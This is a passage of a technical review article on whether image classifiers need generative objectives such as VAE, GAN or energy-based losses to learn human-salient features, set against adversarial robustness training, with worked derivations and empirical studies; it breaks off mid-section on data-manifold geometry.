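# Do classifiers need generative objectives to learn perceptually meaningful features? GANs, VAEs and adversarial robustness compared

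## Salient features, generative models and robust training

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label such as "dog" or "truck". Most are deep neural networks, which are stacks of simple numerical layers whose weights an optimizer adjusts using many labeled examples. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, falls as the network assigns more probability to the correct label, regardless of which properties of the picture the network uses.

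A person recognizes a zebra by its stripes or its horse-like outline. *Salient features* are properties like these, which a person would notice and use to recognize an object. Cross-entropy does not require a network to use them, because any pattern that predicts the label lowers the loss, including patterns too faint or scattered for anyone to see.

The *input-gradient*, the derivative of a classifier's output or loss with respect to each pixel, is one way to check what a network uses. Drawn as an image, it highlights the pixels where a slight change would most alter the result. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) drew these images for networks trained in the ordinary way on handwritten digits, small color photographs and a subset of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs. The networks classified well, but their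 input-gradients looked like noise.

Tsipras and colleagues describe a simple case in which one feature of an input matches the label 95 percent of the time, while many others are each only very slightly correlated with it. A classifier that averages the weak features can exceed 99 percent accuracy, so standard training favors them over the strong one. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a classifier relies on the features people use.

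To help classifiers learn perceptually meaningful features, some researchers add a *generative objective*, a training loss that rewards a model for capturing the distribution of inputs and not only their labels. They reason that a network must represent a zebra's stripes in order to reconstruct or model the zebra. Others add a *robustness objective*, a loss that penalizes changes in the classifier's output under small changes to its input. Researchers disagree about whether classifiers need a generative objective, since robust training seems to produce recognizable features without one.

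### What a representation is

A deep classifier's *representation* of an image is the list of numbers in the layer just before the output. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, write it as $R(x)$, a vector of $k$ numbers computed from an image $x$ of $d$ pixel values, with $k$ usually much smaller than $d$. The output layer is only a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the entries of $R(x)$ for each class. Each entry is a candidate feature, and one can ask whether a person would recognize what makes it large.

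For standard networks the answer is discouraging. Engstrom and colleagues took two unrelated images, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and looked for a change $\delta$ to $x_1$ that would give it the representation of $x_2$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\rVert_2$$

The search succeeded easily, and the altered image still looked almost identical to $x_1$. So the network had nearly the same representation for two pictures that looked unrelated to a person. This could not happen if $R(x)$ encoded salient features, because images that share their salient features ought to look alike.

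### How researchers test for salience

The quickest way to test whether a classifier has learned perceptually meaningful features is to look at its input-gradients. When they trace features people recognize, so that following them makes an image look like the target class, they are called *perceptually aligned gradients*. The term has caused some confusion. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) pointed out in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that some researchers used it for gradients that highlight the relevant parts of an image rather than distractors, while others used it for gradients that can be followed step by step to synthesize an image. A network might have one of these properties without the other.

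Judging alignment by eye is also imprecise. Srinivas and colleagues therefore measure it as the perceptual similarity between a classifier's input-gradient and the *score*, which is the gradient of the log-probability of an input with respect to its pixels. The score comes from a generative model such as a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps. This makes comparisons repeatable, but a high value directly shows only that the classifier's gradients resemble those of a generative model. Treating this resemblance as agreement with human perception is an assumption, and it needs scrutiny in a debate about whether generative training is necessary.

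A more demanding test optimizes an image. Start from a photograph or from random noise, $x_0$, and change the pixels so as to raise the output for one class, or a single entry $i$ of the representation:

$$\max_{\delta}\ R(x_0+\delta)_i$$

The next step is to check whether anything recognizable has appeared in the image. Engstrom and colleagues found that with standard networks, the entry is easy to increase, but the image tends to look meaningless and often hardly differs from the starting point. Researchers can get somewhat better pictures by adding a penalty that favors natural-looking images during the search, but then it is hard to know how much of the result comes from the network and how much from the penalty. The test is most informative when the optimizer follows only the network's gradient.

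Both procedures rely on someone's subjective judgment of a picture. An alternative is to give people and networks the same images and compare their answers. *Error consistency* measures how far two observers make errors on the same images, beyond what chance predicts. The correction for chance matters because two observers who are each right 80 percent of the time, with unrelated errors, will still both be right or both be wrong on 68 percent of images.

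Another comparison with people, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025), tested twenty people and a range of networks on the same 800 images from sixteen everyday categories, suppressing shape, texture or color one at a time. The people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds. Shuffling the tiles of a six-by-six grid, which destroys local shape, left people with 76 percent of their original accuracy and a conventionally trained ResNet-50 with 28 percent. (ResNet-50 is a widely used convolutional network, or CNN, which applies the same small filters across the whole image.) Smoothing away texture left that network with 80 percent. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62 percent under shuffling, so changing the training alone closed most of the gap with people.

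The remaining test sets cues against each other. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used an image-editing technique called style transfer to make pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. A standard ResNet-50 labeled that picture "Indian elephant" with 63.9 percent confidence. The summary statistic for such trials is *shape bias*, which *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) defines as

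$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{\text{shape choices}}{\text{shape choices}+\text{texture choices}}$$

Shape bias excludes answers that match neither cue, so a network that names one of the two cues in only a tenth of trials can have the same shape bias as one that names a cue in every trial. In 2018 the networks leaned strongly toward texture and people toward shape, and this became the standard evidence that CNNs work differently from human vision.

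Burgert and colleagues dispute what that experiment showed. The borrowed texture covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the image than the shape did. It also carried color and fragments of outline. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them toward shape. In the suppression experiment, the older CNN depended mainly on local shape and much less on texture. The objection is a good one, because a low shape bias shows which cue a network follows when cues conflict, but not what it depends on in an ordinary photograph.

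### The VAE and the GAN

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the *variational autoencoder*, or VAE. It has two networks. An encoder turns an image $x$ into a probability distribution $q(z\mid x)$ over short codes $z$, and a decoder turns a code back into a distribution $p(x\mid z)$ over images. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big]+D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big)$$

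The expectation on the left is a *reconstruction loss*, a generative objective that penalizes the difference between an input and the model's reconstruction of it. To produce the reconstruction, the model encodes the image, samples a code, and decodes it. If the decoder's distribution is a Gaussian of fixed width, the loss amounts to the squared error summed over pixels. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It keeps the codes near a fixed prior $p(z)$, usually a standard normal distribution. Without it, the encoder could map each image to a separate, distant region of the code space, and a code drawn at random from the prior would not decode to a recognizable image.

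With its sign reversed, the same formula is a lower bound on $\log p(x)$, the log-probability of the image under the model. Training a VAE therefore also raises this bound for real images.

The *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, works quite differently. In the design that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed, a generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an image, and a discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training data:

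$$\min_G\max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

Updates to the discriminator raise this quantity by separating real images from generated ones, and updates to the generator lower it by making them harder to separate. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the discriminator to police and the generator to counterfeiters. For a fixed generator with image distribution $p_g$, the optimal discriminator is $p_{\text{data}}(x)/(p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x))$. If the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly, this ratio is one half everywhere and the discriminator does no better than chance.

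A plain GAN has no reconstruction loss. Its generator starts from noise, and its objective doesn't compare a generated image with any particular real one. It also can't reconstruct a given photograph, because it has no encoder to find the right code. *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues, 2015) had to leave the GAN out of its comparison of reconstructions for this reason. An argument that assumes both VAEs and GANs must reconstruct their input is therefore mistaken about plain GANs.

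Some GAN variants do have a reconstruction loss. One is the VAE/GAN of Larsen and colleagues, in which a single network serves as both the VAE's decoder and the GAN's generator. Its loss compares the original and the copy in a hidden layer of the discriminator instead of pixel by pixel. Larsen and colleagues chose this because shifting an image slightly can produce a large pixel error that a person would barely notice.

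Two other groups found a way to get an encoder without adding a reconstruction loss. Dumoulin, Belghazi and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarially Learned Inference*, call the design ALI, and Donahue, Darrell and Krähenbühl (2016), in *Adversarial Feature Learning*, who arrived at it independently, call it the bidirectional GAN, or BiGAN. Here the discriminator receives pairs. Each pair is either a real photograph with the code that the encoder $E$ assigns to it, or a random code with the image that the generator makes from it:

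$$\min_{G,E}\max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x,E(x))\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z),z)\big)\big]$$

The encoder never receives a generated image, and no term measures the distance between a photograph and its copy.

The BiGAN objective encourages reconstruction even without an explicit reconstruction loss. Donahue and colleagues proved that at the optimum the encoder and generator invert each other, so that $G(E(x))=x$ for almost every real image. They also showed that, given a perfect discriminator, the objective can be rewritten as an $\ell_0$ autoencoder loss, which rewards only exact copies. In their experiments, the two networks inverted each other approximately but rarely exactly. Good features from a BiGAN would therefore show that an explicit reconstruction loss is unnecessary, but not that a network can learn such features without any pressure toward reconstruction.

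### Reconstruction losses and density terms

A generative objective need not involve rebuilding anything. A *density term* fits the probability of inputs, or its gradient, without rebuilding any input. The example that matters most for classifiers is the *joint energy-based model*, or JEM, from Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*. An ordinary classifier produces one number per class, the logit $g(x)_y$, and converts the logits into label probabilities with the softmax formula:

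$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(g(x)_y)}{\sum_{y'}\exp(g(x)_{y'})}$$

A JEM uses the same logits to define a probability for the image and label together, $p(x,y)=\exp(g(x)_y)/Z$, where $Z$ is the constant that makes all the probabilities add up to one. Summing over labels gives a density for the image alone:

$$p(x)=\frac{\sum_y\exp(g(x)_y)}{Z}$$

Since $\log p(x,y)=\log p(x)+\log p(y\mid x)$, training splits into two parts. *Versatile Energy-Based Probabilistic Models for High Energy Physics* (2023) describes training $p(y\mid x)$ with the usual cross-entropy and $p(x)$ with contrastive divergence, which raises the density at real images and lowers it at images sampled from the model. Neither part uses a decoder or reconstructs the input.

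The formulas also show that label training does not fully determine the logits. Adding the same amount $c(x)$ to every logit leaves the label probabilities, and therefore the cross-entropy loss, unchanged, but multiplies the numerator of $p(x)$ by $e^{c(x)}$. Two networks can therefore make identical predictions and yet have very different gradients for an individual logit. The density term removes that freedom, because in a JEM the pixel gradient of the logit for class $y$ is the model's score for images of that class. This matters when comparing gradient pictures, because such a shift can change the gradient of a logit without changing the gradient of the cross-entropy loss.

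The two kinds of objective are not perfectly distinct. A VAE has a reconstruction loss and also bounds the density. Denoising autoencoders learn to restore corrupted inputs, but Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the learning rules for these models closely resemble score matching, which fits the gradient of the log-density. A GAN fits the distribution of images without representing $p(x)$ explicitly.

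| Objective | Rebuilds the input? | Treatment of the image distribution |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | Yes, usually in pixels | Raises a lower bound on $\log p(x)$ |
| Plain GAN | No | Matches it through samples only |
| VAE/GAN | Yes, in discriminator features | Matches it through samples |
| ALI, BiGAN | Not in the loss, but at the optimum | Matches images and codes jointly, through samples |
| JEM | No | Fits $p(x)$ up to a constant |

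### Adversarial training

Robust training grew out of the discovery of adversarial examples, images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a classifier gets them wrong. *Adversarial training* is a robustness objective that trains on the worst-case small perturbation of each input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimum over a maximum:

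$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

$\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $L$ for the classification loss and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of permitted perturbations. The inner maximization finds the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Projected gradient descent searches for the perturbation by taking repeated steps along the input-gradient in the direction that raises the loss, moving the image back into the permitted set whenever a step leaves it. The permitted perturbations are small; in one of the settings that Tsipras and colleagues used for small color photographs, no color value could change by more than 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

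The word "adversarial" means different things in GANs and in adversarial training. The adversary in a GAN is a second network that separates real images from generated ones, while in adversarial training it is a search for changes to real, labeled images. The adversarial training loss has no term for how probable an image is. Tsipras and colleagues remarked in 2018 that robust classifiers interpolate between classes much as GANs do, but sharing a min-max form with GANs does not make the robustness objective generative.

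*Gradient-norm regularization* is closely related to adversarial training, but it penalizes the size of the input-gradient directly instead of searching for adversarial perturbations. Srinivas and colleagues describe it as equivalent to training on images with random noise added, in the limit of infinitely many noise samples. Neither method's objective includes a term for the distribution of images.

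### Sufficient, necessary or merely helpful

Tsipras and colleagues suggested that adversarial training alone "might be sufficient to yield more human-aligned gradients", but called their experiments exploratory. If they were right, the implications for generative objectives depend on which of three claims is meant, and people on both sides have tended to conflate them.

One claim is that a generative objective is *sufficient* for salient features, meaning that any model trained with one will learn them. A single generative model whose features people cannot recognize would refute this. Donahue and colleagues hypothesized that BiGAN codes would be useful for tasks such as classification because the codes capture meaningful attributes of images. Finding that the codes are useful would not show that they are salient, however, since standard classifiers learn many extremely useful features that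 nobody recognizes.

A second claim is that classifiers *need* a generative objective to learn salient features. One classifier with salient features and no generative term in its loss would be enough to refute it. If one can synthesize images by following a robust network's gradients, the network may well have learned something about how images are distributed. Defenders of the claim could therefore argue that robust training is a form of generative modeling. But a generative objective is a kind of training loss, and the adversarial loss rewards only correct labels on perturbed images. If a network learns a model of images without being rewarded for it, that is evidence against the claim.

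The weakest claim is that a generative objective *helps* without being sufficient or necessary. A single example cannot settle this. Testing it requires a controlled comparison that keeps architecture, data and labels fixed and changes only the weight on the generative term. Comparing a VAE's encoder with an off-the-shelf classifier is not such a test, because the two differ in almost everything. The baseline also matters, since a term that improves the gradients of a standard classifier may add nothing to one that is already robust. The kind of generative term matters too, so a benefit from a JEM's density term would not be evidence that reconstruction helps.

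## What a reconstruction loss makes a network keep

The case for reconstruction starts from the fact that a network cannot rebuild a picture of a zebra without storing something about the zebra. It takes four more steps to conclude that a classifier will rely on the stripes.

1. A network can rebuild an input only from a code that retains information about it.
2. What people notice in an image is what makes up most of it.
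3. So a code good enough to rebuild the image holds its salient features.
4. So a classifier that uses the code relies on those features.

Researchers still argue that accurate reconstruction requires meaningful features. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, maintain that a model must understand geometry, materials and semantics to predict pixels accurately. *Building The Ph(ysical)AI Layer Of Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats reconstruction quality as a measure of how meaningful the learned features are, and supports this with a control in which the same network with random weights produces only gray fields. The control shows that a faithful copy requires learned features, but not whether a person would recognize those features.

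### Testing the steps

Step 1 is true but rules out very little. A code with as many numbers as the image has pixels can simply be a copy. A narrower code has to leave something out, and the loss determines what. For squared error and a linear autoencoder (one whose encoder and decoder only take weighted sums), the answer is exact. It comes from *principal component analysis*, or PCA, which finds the direction in which a dataset varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th direction, the smallest error that a code of $K$ numbers can reach is

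$$\min\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2=\sum_{i>K}\lambda_i$$

The best code keeps the $K$ directions of greatest variance and drops the rest, regardless of what any direction means to a person.

Step 2 is therefore the doubtful one, because people do not notice things in proportion to their squared error. Suppose a photograph shows a small bird against 10,000 pixels of sky. A brightness error of 5 in each sky pixel, on the 0 to 255 scale, adds 250,000 to the squared error, though hardly anyone would see it. An error of 100 in each of the 20 pixels of the bird's eye adds only 200,000.

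A low total error can hide a large omission in other kinds of data too. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined autoencoders that reconstruct the internal activations of language models. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders accounted for 99.96 percent of the variance, but nearly all of that variance lay along a single direction. They missed 33 percent of the variance outside it.

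Step 4 can fail even if the first three hold. A code that retains everything includes the stripes, but it also includes every faint pattern that happens to predict the label, and cross-entropy still rewards whichever combination predicts best. Retaining salient features in the code lets the classifier use them but doesn't make it do so. Experiments are needed to show whether classifiers trained with reconstruction losses do use them.

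### One strong feature and 900 weak ones

The distribution that Tsipras and colleagues used to explain why standard training favors weak features can also test reconstruction. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The strong feature $x_1$ equals $y$ with probability 0.95 and $-y$ otherwise. This example uses $d=900$ weak features, $x_2$ to $x_{901}$, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $0.1y$ and variance 1. The strong feature represents the zebra's stripes, and the weak features represent patterns too faint for anyone to see.

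The average of the weak features has mean $0.1y$ and standard deviation $1/30$, so its sign matches the label 99.87 percent of the time. An adversary who can shift each weak feature by 0.2 can move that mean to $-0.1y$, which reduces accuracy to 0.13 percent. The classifier that minimizes cross-entropy also falls below 1 percent accuracy after this shift, because the weak features together outweigh $x_1$, even though it gives $x_1$ some weight.

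When the adversary can shift every feature by 0.2, any weight on a weak feature hurts a linear classifier, because the worst-case shift reverses that feature's relation to the label. Robust training therefore favors a classifier that ignores the weak features and uses $x_1$, whose sign a shift of 0.2 cannot change. This classifier is right 95 percent of the time, with or without the adversary.

Tsipras and colleagues did not consider autoencoders, and the autoencoder calculation that follows is this reference's own. Take the smallest possible autoencoder, which compresses the 901 features to one weighted sum and multiplies that sum by the same weights to rebuild them. Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026), in *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, restate the classical result that the best weights are those of the leading principal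 component. All the weak features are alike, so they enter through their normalized sum, $s=(x_2+\dots+x_{901})/30$, which has mean $3y$ and variance 1 around that mean. The covariance matrix of $x_1$ and $s$ is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2.7\\ 2.7 & 10\end{pmatrix}$$

The 10 is the variance of $s$, $3^2+1$, and the 2.7 is 3 times 0.9, the average of $x_1y$. The leading direction of this matrix has variance 10.75 and puts weight 0.96 on $s$ and 0.27 on $x_1$. The autoencoder therefore builds its code mostly from the weak features, and a classifier that uses the sign of the code fails much as the average does.

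| Training | Weight on $x_1$ | Weight on $s$ | Accuracy | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 0 | 1 | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Standard (cross-entropy) | 0.44 | 0.90 | 99.95% | 0.6% |
| One-unit autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.96 | 99.93% | 0.3% |
| Robust | 1 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| One-unit autoencoder, $x_1$ multiplied by ten | 0.96 | 0.27 | 95% | 95% |

A network trained on reconstruction relies on the strong feature, $x_1$, even less than one trained with cross-entropy. The sign of its code still matches $x_1$ on 95 percent of inputs, because both follow the label. When the adversary shifts the weak features, the code usually flips and the network reconstructs $x_1$ with the wrong sign. So being able to read a salient feature off a code does not establish that the network computed the code from that feature.

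A wider code does not help until it is as wide as the input. The direction that separates $x_1$ from $s$ has variance 0.25. The 899 remaining directions among the weak features are pure noise with variance 1, so minimizing squared error favors keeping all of them over that direction. An autoencoder with 900 units for 901 features would account for 99.97 percent of the variance and still omit it. One with 901 units would learn it last, because gradient descent fits high-variance directions faster.

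The last row of the table comes from multiplying $x_1$ by ten, giving it the values $\pm10$. It is as informative about the label as before, but its variance is now 100, and the autoencoder's weights swap. The code follows $x_1$ and keeps its 95 percent accuracy under the shift. Whether reconstruction finds the salient feature therefore depends on the units of measurement. For images, the equivalent of units is how many pixels a feature covers and how strongly it contrasts with its surroundings.

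A linear example is limited because real autoencoders are nonlinear and might find salient features that PCA misses. Conde Mendes and colleagues constructed data with two hidden factors, one of which cannot be detected from the covariance, and proved that an autoencoder with a single nonlinear unit can recover both, while PCA recovers only one. But in the same construction, the linear autoencoder reached a lower reconstruction error despite learning the poorer representation, so a falling reconstruction loss would not show that a network had found such features.

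### Which part of an image predicts its label

The example assumes that the faint patterns add up to something with high variance, which photographs need not satisfy. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, measured where the information about labels lies in real images. They began with a linear model in which an encoder $V$ feeds both a classifier $W$ and a decoder $Z$:

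$$\lVert W^{\top}V^{\top}X-Y\rVert_F^2+\lambda\,\lVert Z^{\top}V^{\top}X-X\rVert_F^2$$

The columns of $X$ are the images, $Y$ holds the labels and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the reconstruction loss. At $\lambda=0$ the solution is ordinary least-squares prediction of the labels, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches PCA. Balestriero and LeCun proved that changing $\lambda$ leaves the code unchanged only if the $K$ leading patterns of variation across the images coincide with those across the labels. None of their datasets met that condition. Images without backgrounds came close when the code was a fifth the size of the input. For TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small images, the match improved only in proportion to the size of the code and was complete only when the code was as large as the image.

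They then tested deep networks. They split each image into a part lying in the high-variance directions and a part lying in the low-variance ones, and trained a small convolutional network on one part at a time. On TinyImageNet, the network reached 45 percent accuracy using the directions that held 90 percent of the pixel variance, and 55 percent using the lowest-variance directions, which held only 20 percent. The low-variance part also gave better accuracy on their other datasets, except those without backgrounds.

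An autoencoder also learns the less useful features first. Balestriero and LeCun tracked the reconstructions of convolutional and fully connected autoencoders during training, and found that high-variance directions in the data appeared first, while low-variance ones appeared exponentially more slowly. This would explain why an autoencoder's features keep improving for classification long after its reconstructions look good.

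Their remaining experiment bears directly on step 3. They trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes, identical except that one also had a label loss on its code. Both reached the same reconstruction error on training and test images, but classification accuracy from the code ranged from 50 percent to almost 90 percent. Autoencoders can therefore reconstruct images well with very different features, and in this experiment the labels accounted for the difference.

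The pairs also show that reconstruction and classification can share a code when the code is large enough. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction*, had more difficulty combining the two in CLIP, a family of image encoders trained to match pictures with captions. Reconstruction preserved details such as pose and orientation, while a contrastive loss, which pulls the codes of related images together and pushes others apart, suppressed variation within a class. Simply adding the two losses made their gradients interfere. Han and colleagues instead trained the encoder so that its code for an image reconstructs that image better than codes from other images do. Their results don't contradict those from the pairs, because they used much larger encoders and a different discriminative loss, but it is unsafe to assume that a reconstruction term won't harm a classifier.

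### A dispute about the projections

A few months later, *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues, 2024) pointed out a flaw in the comparison of 45 with 55 percent, without disputing the numbers. A few directions hold most of the variance in natural images, so a low-variance part with a comparable share of the variance needs nearly all the remaining directions. The experiment therefore compared a description of each image that used few directions with one that used very many.

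When Ramesh and colleagues instead compared bands containing equal numbers of principal components, the high-variance band usually predicted labels best, but almost any other band could predict them to some degree. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, even the last band gave 20 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent for guessing. They concluded that information about labels is spread redundantly over the whole image, and that the slow training of autoencoders may have another cause.

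This weakens the case for the word "uninformative" in Balestriero and LeCun's title. For a given number of directions, the ones that reconstruction favors are a good choice. But a code can capture 90 percent of the variance and still discard much of what a classifier could use.

Ramesh and colleagues also filtered ImageNet photographs to a band of high spatial frequencies, leaving pictures that people could not recognize. A network trained on these pictures still classified with 65 percent accuracy. So part of an image can be highly predictive but not salient. This also means that we can't tell from accuracy on a projection whether people would use the information in it. In this dispute, "perception" means performance on tasks such as classification, and neither side measured agreement with people.

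When Ramesh and colleagues removed the low frequencies from test images, networks trained on whole photographs fell to 0.1 percent accuracy on ImageNet, which is chance. Low frequencies carry most of an image's variance, so ordinary classifiers already depend mainly on the high-variance part of the image. If that holds generally, a reconstruction loss pulls the code toward directions the classifier already uses, and it is hard to see how that alone would correct a reliance on the wrong features.

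Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza (2026), in *Handwritten Text Recognition Lives in the High-Pixel Variance Subspace*, repeated the projection test on six collections of handwriting in five languages and found the opposite of Balestriero and LeCun's result. A small share of the high-variance directions was enough to read the text almost as well as from the full image, while the low-variance directions were nearly useless. A line of writing is ink on a plain background, so the pen strokes that people read are also what varies most between images. Handwriting is therefore a real counterpart of the example with $x_1$ multiplied by ten.

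Reconstruction did correspondingly well on handwriting. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza pretrained the same network with six methods on the same handwriting, froze it, and trained a small text reader on its features. The *masked autoencoder*, which hides patches of an image and predicts their pixels from the visible ones, did best, with errors on 5.5 percent of characters. The best method that did not predict pixels had errors on 10.6 percent, and the worst on 19.2 percent. Step 2 is therefore close to true for handwriting, but much less so for a photograph with a cluttered background.

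### How the corruption changes the code

Most modern autoencoders rebuild an image from a damaged copy, and the kind of damage strongly affects what they keep. Balestriero and LeCun proved that adding Gaussian noise of equal strength to every pixel leaves the ranking of the directions unchanged in a linear autoencoder, so the code keeps the same directions and predicts labels exactly as well as it would without the noise. In the worked example, an autoencoder trained with such noise would still put weight 0.96 on the weak sum.

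Masking parts of the input changes which features a reconstruction loss favors. In Balestriero and LeCun's linear analysis, masking brought reconstruction closer to classification on CIFAR-100, where the two were poorly matched. On handwritten Arabic digits, where they already matched well, masking anything larger than single pixels made the match worse. The best patch size varied by dataset. They also note that masking raises a masked autoencoder's accuracy on ImageNet from about 50 to 74 percent.

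Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, worked out when corruption removes an unwanted feature. They divided the input of a linear model into relevant directions and irrelevant noise. Suppose the only corruption is extra noise of the irrelevant kind, scaled by a factor $\alpha$. With unlimited data, their condition for the encoder to discard the irrelevant directions then reduces to

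$$\alpha^2>\frac{v_{\text{irrelevant}}}{v_{\text{relevant}}}-1$$

where $v_{\text{irrelevant}}$ is the largest irrelevant variance and $v_{\text{relevant}}$ the smallest relevant one. If the irrelevant features are weaker than the relevant ones, reconstruction ignores them without any corruption. If they are stronger, the corruption has to drown them out, and more data cannot take its place. A supervised classifier in the same model does learn to ignore them from enough labeled examples.

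The weak features in the worked example are a harder case because they do predict the label, so a standard classifier would keep using them even with more labels. Corrupting the input could still make an autoencoder drop them. With strong enough noise along their sum $s$, the autoencoder could no longer use $s$ to reconstruct anything, and its code would follow $x_1$. But whoever chose that noise would have to know beforehand which features were unwanted, so the preference for $x_1$ would come from that knowledge rather than from reconstruction itself.

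Van Assel and colleagues compared reconstruction with *joint-embedding* methods, which train a network to give similar codes to two altered versions of an image without rebuilding pixels. They corrupted photographs from 100 ImageNet classes at five levels of severity and trained a linear classifier on each network's frozen features. From the mildest to the most severe corruption, the masked autoencoder lost 25.1 percent of its accuracy on average, while DINO, a joint-embedding method with the same type of network, lost 10.5 percent. This fits the theory, since the corruptions add strong variation unrelated to the label.

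*From Pixels to Components* (Bizeul, Sutter and colleagues, 2025) later made masking more effective by hiding principal components instead of patches. Hiding patches can remove a small object entirely, or leave so much of the background visible that the missing part is easy to guess. A principal component usually spreads over the whole picture. With the amount of masking tuned for each method, the accuracy of a linear classifier on frozen features rose from 50.7 to 59.0 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 15.5 to 22.5 percent on TinyImageNet. The architecture and the general form of the loss stayed the same, so the gain is good evidence that the choice of corruption shapes the features.

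Yang and colleagues kept patches but hid them in larger blocks, because a network can fill in a single missing patch by copying its neighbors "without genuine visual understanding". They also found that in a masked autoencoder with 32 encoder layers, the most useful features appeared around layer 20. They suspect that the later layers were filling in detail, which is the decoder's job, so they gave their model, Pixio, a deeper decoder. Trained on two billion images, Pixio estimated depth in indoor scenes with a typical error of 0.268, compared with 0.320 for DINOv3, a larger joint-embedding model. It also did better than DINOv3 at rebuilding three-dimensional scenes and about as well at outlining objects.

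Pixio is the best recent evidence for step 3, since a network that can recover depth and object outlines from its code has kept much of what people see in a picture. Yang and colleagues focused on these tasks rather than classification, which they think is now better left to models trained on both text and images. The results therefore do not test step 4. A classifier built on Pixio's features could still distinguish a horse from a zebra by some faint pattern that the code also kept.

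## Why robust training could give the same features without a generative loss

A reconstruction loss can make a network keep salient features, but it does not stop a classifier from using faint patterns that the code also kept. Robust training acts on those patterns directly. Tsipras et al. and Engstrom et al. give the same argument for why this should lead to salient features. A classifier with a low adversarial loss is right about nearly every permitted version of an image, so its answer cannot depend on anything that a permitted change can reverse. Because researchers choose permitted changes that are too small for people to notice, the classifier cannot rely on patterns that people cannot see and has to predict the label from what remains.

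Tsipras and colleagues tested this on a small scale with linear classifiers that distinguished handwritten 5s from 7s. Standard training put weight even on pixels barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training put none on pixels below a certain correlation. They then used standard training on only the well-correlated pixels, and the resulting classifier was robust. Adding weaker pixels back raised accuracy but lowered robustness, so in this case, at least, adversarial training worked by removing weakly correlated features.

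Choosing which changes to permit brings human knowledge into training. Engstrom and colleagues call this choice a user-specified prior and compare it to convolution, which engineers built into networks so that they would respond to an object the same way wherever it appears. Robust classifiers depend on this choice as well as on labels, so they are not evidence that labels alone lead to salient features. The results of reconstruction also depend on a human choice, that of which corruption to use.

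The set of allowed changes supplies little knowledge, though. It usually contains every change up to a given size, in any combination of pixels, and has no information about edges, objects or parts. It also matches human vision only roughly. People ignore a shift of the whole picture by a few pixels, which can alter pixel values far more than the set allows. Tsipras and colleagues note that the right set depends on the domain, and that other researchers have used rotations and smooth deformations instead. The invariance argument thus explains why faint patterns disappear. It doesn't explain why the surviving features should trace recognizable objects, since a jumbled, high-contrast texture would also be hard to reverse with small changes.

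### On and off the data manifold

Srinivas and colleagues explain the recognizable features geometrically. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and almost every combination looks like static. Suppose real images lie on a much lower-dimensional surface, the *data manifold*. At an image $x$, the tangent space of this surface contains the directions in which $x$ can change slightly and still be a plausible image, such as those that turn a zebra's head or darken its stripes. Let $P_x$ be the projection onto the tangent space. Noise $u$ is *on-manifold* if it lies in the tangent space, so that $P_xu=u$, and *off-manifold* if it is perpendicular to it, so that $P_xu=0$. Off-manifold noise looks like static laid over the picture.

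For one output $f$ of a classifier, two ratios describe how it treats these directions:

$$\rho_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\big]^2}{\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+u)-f(x)\big]^2}\qquad\qquad \rho_2=\frac{\lVert\nabla f(x)-P_x\nabla f(x)\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2}$$

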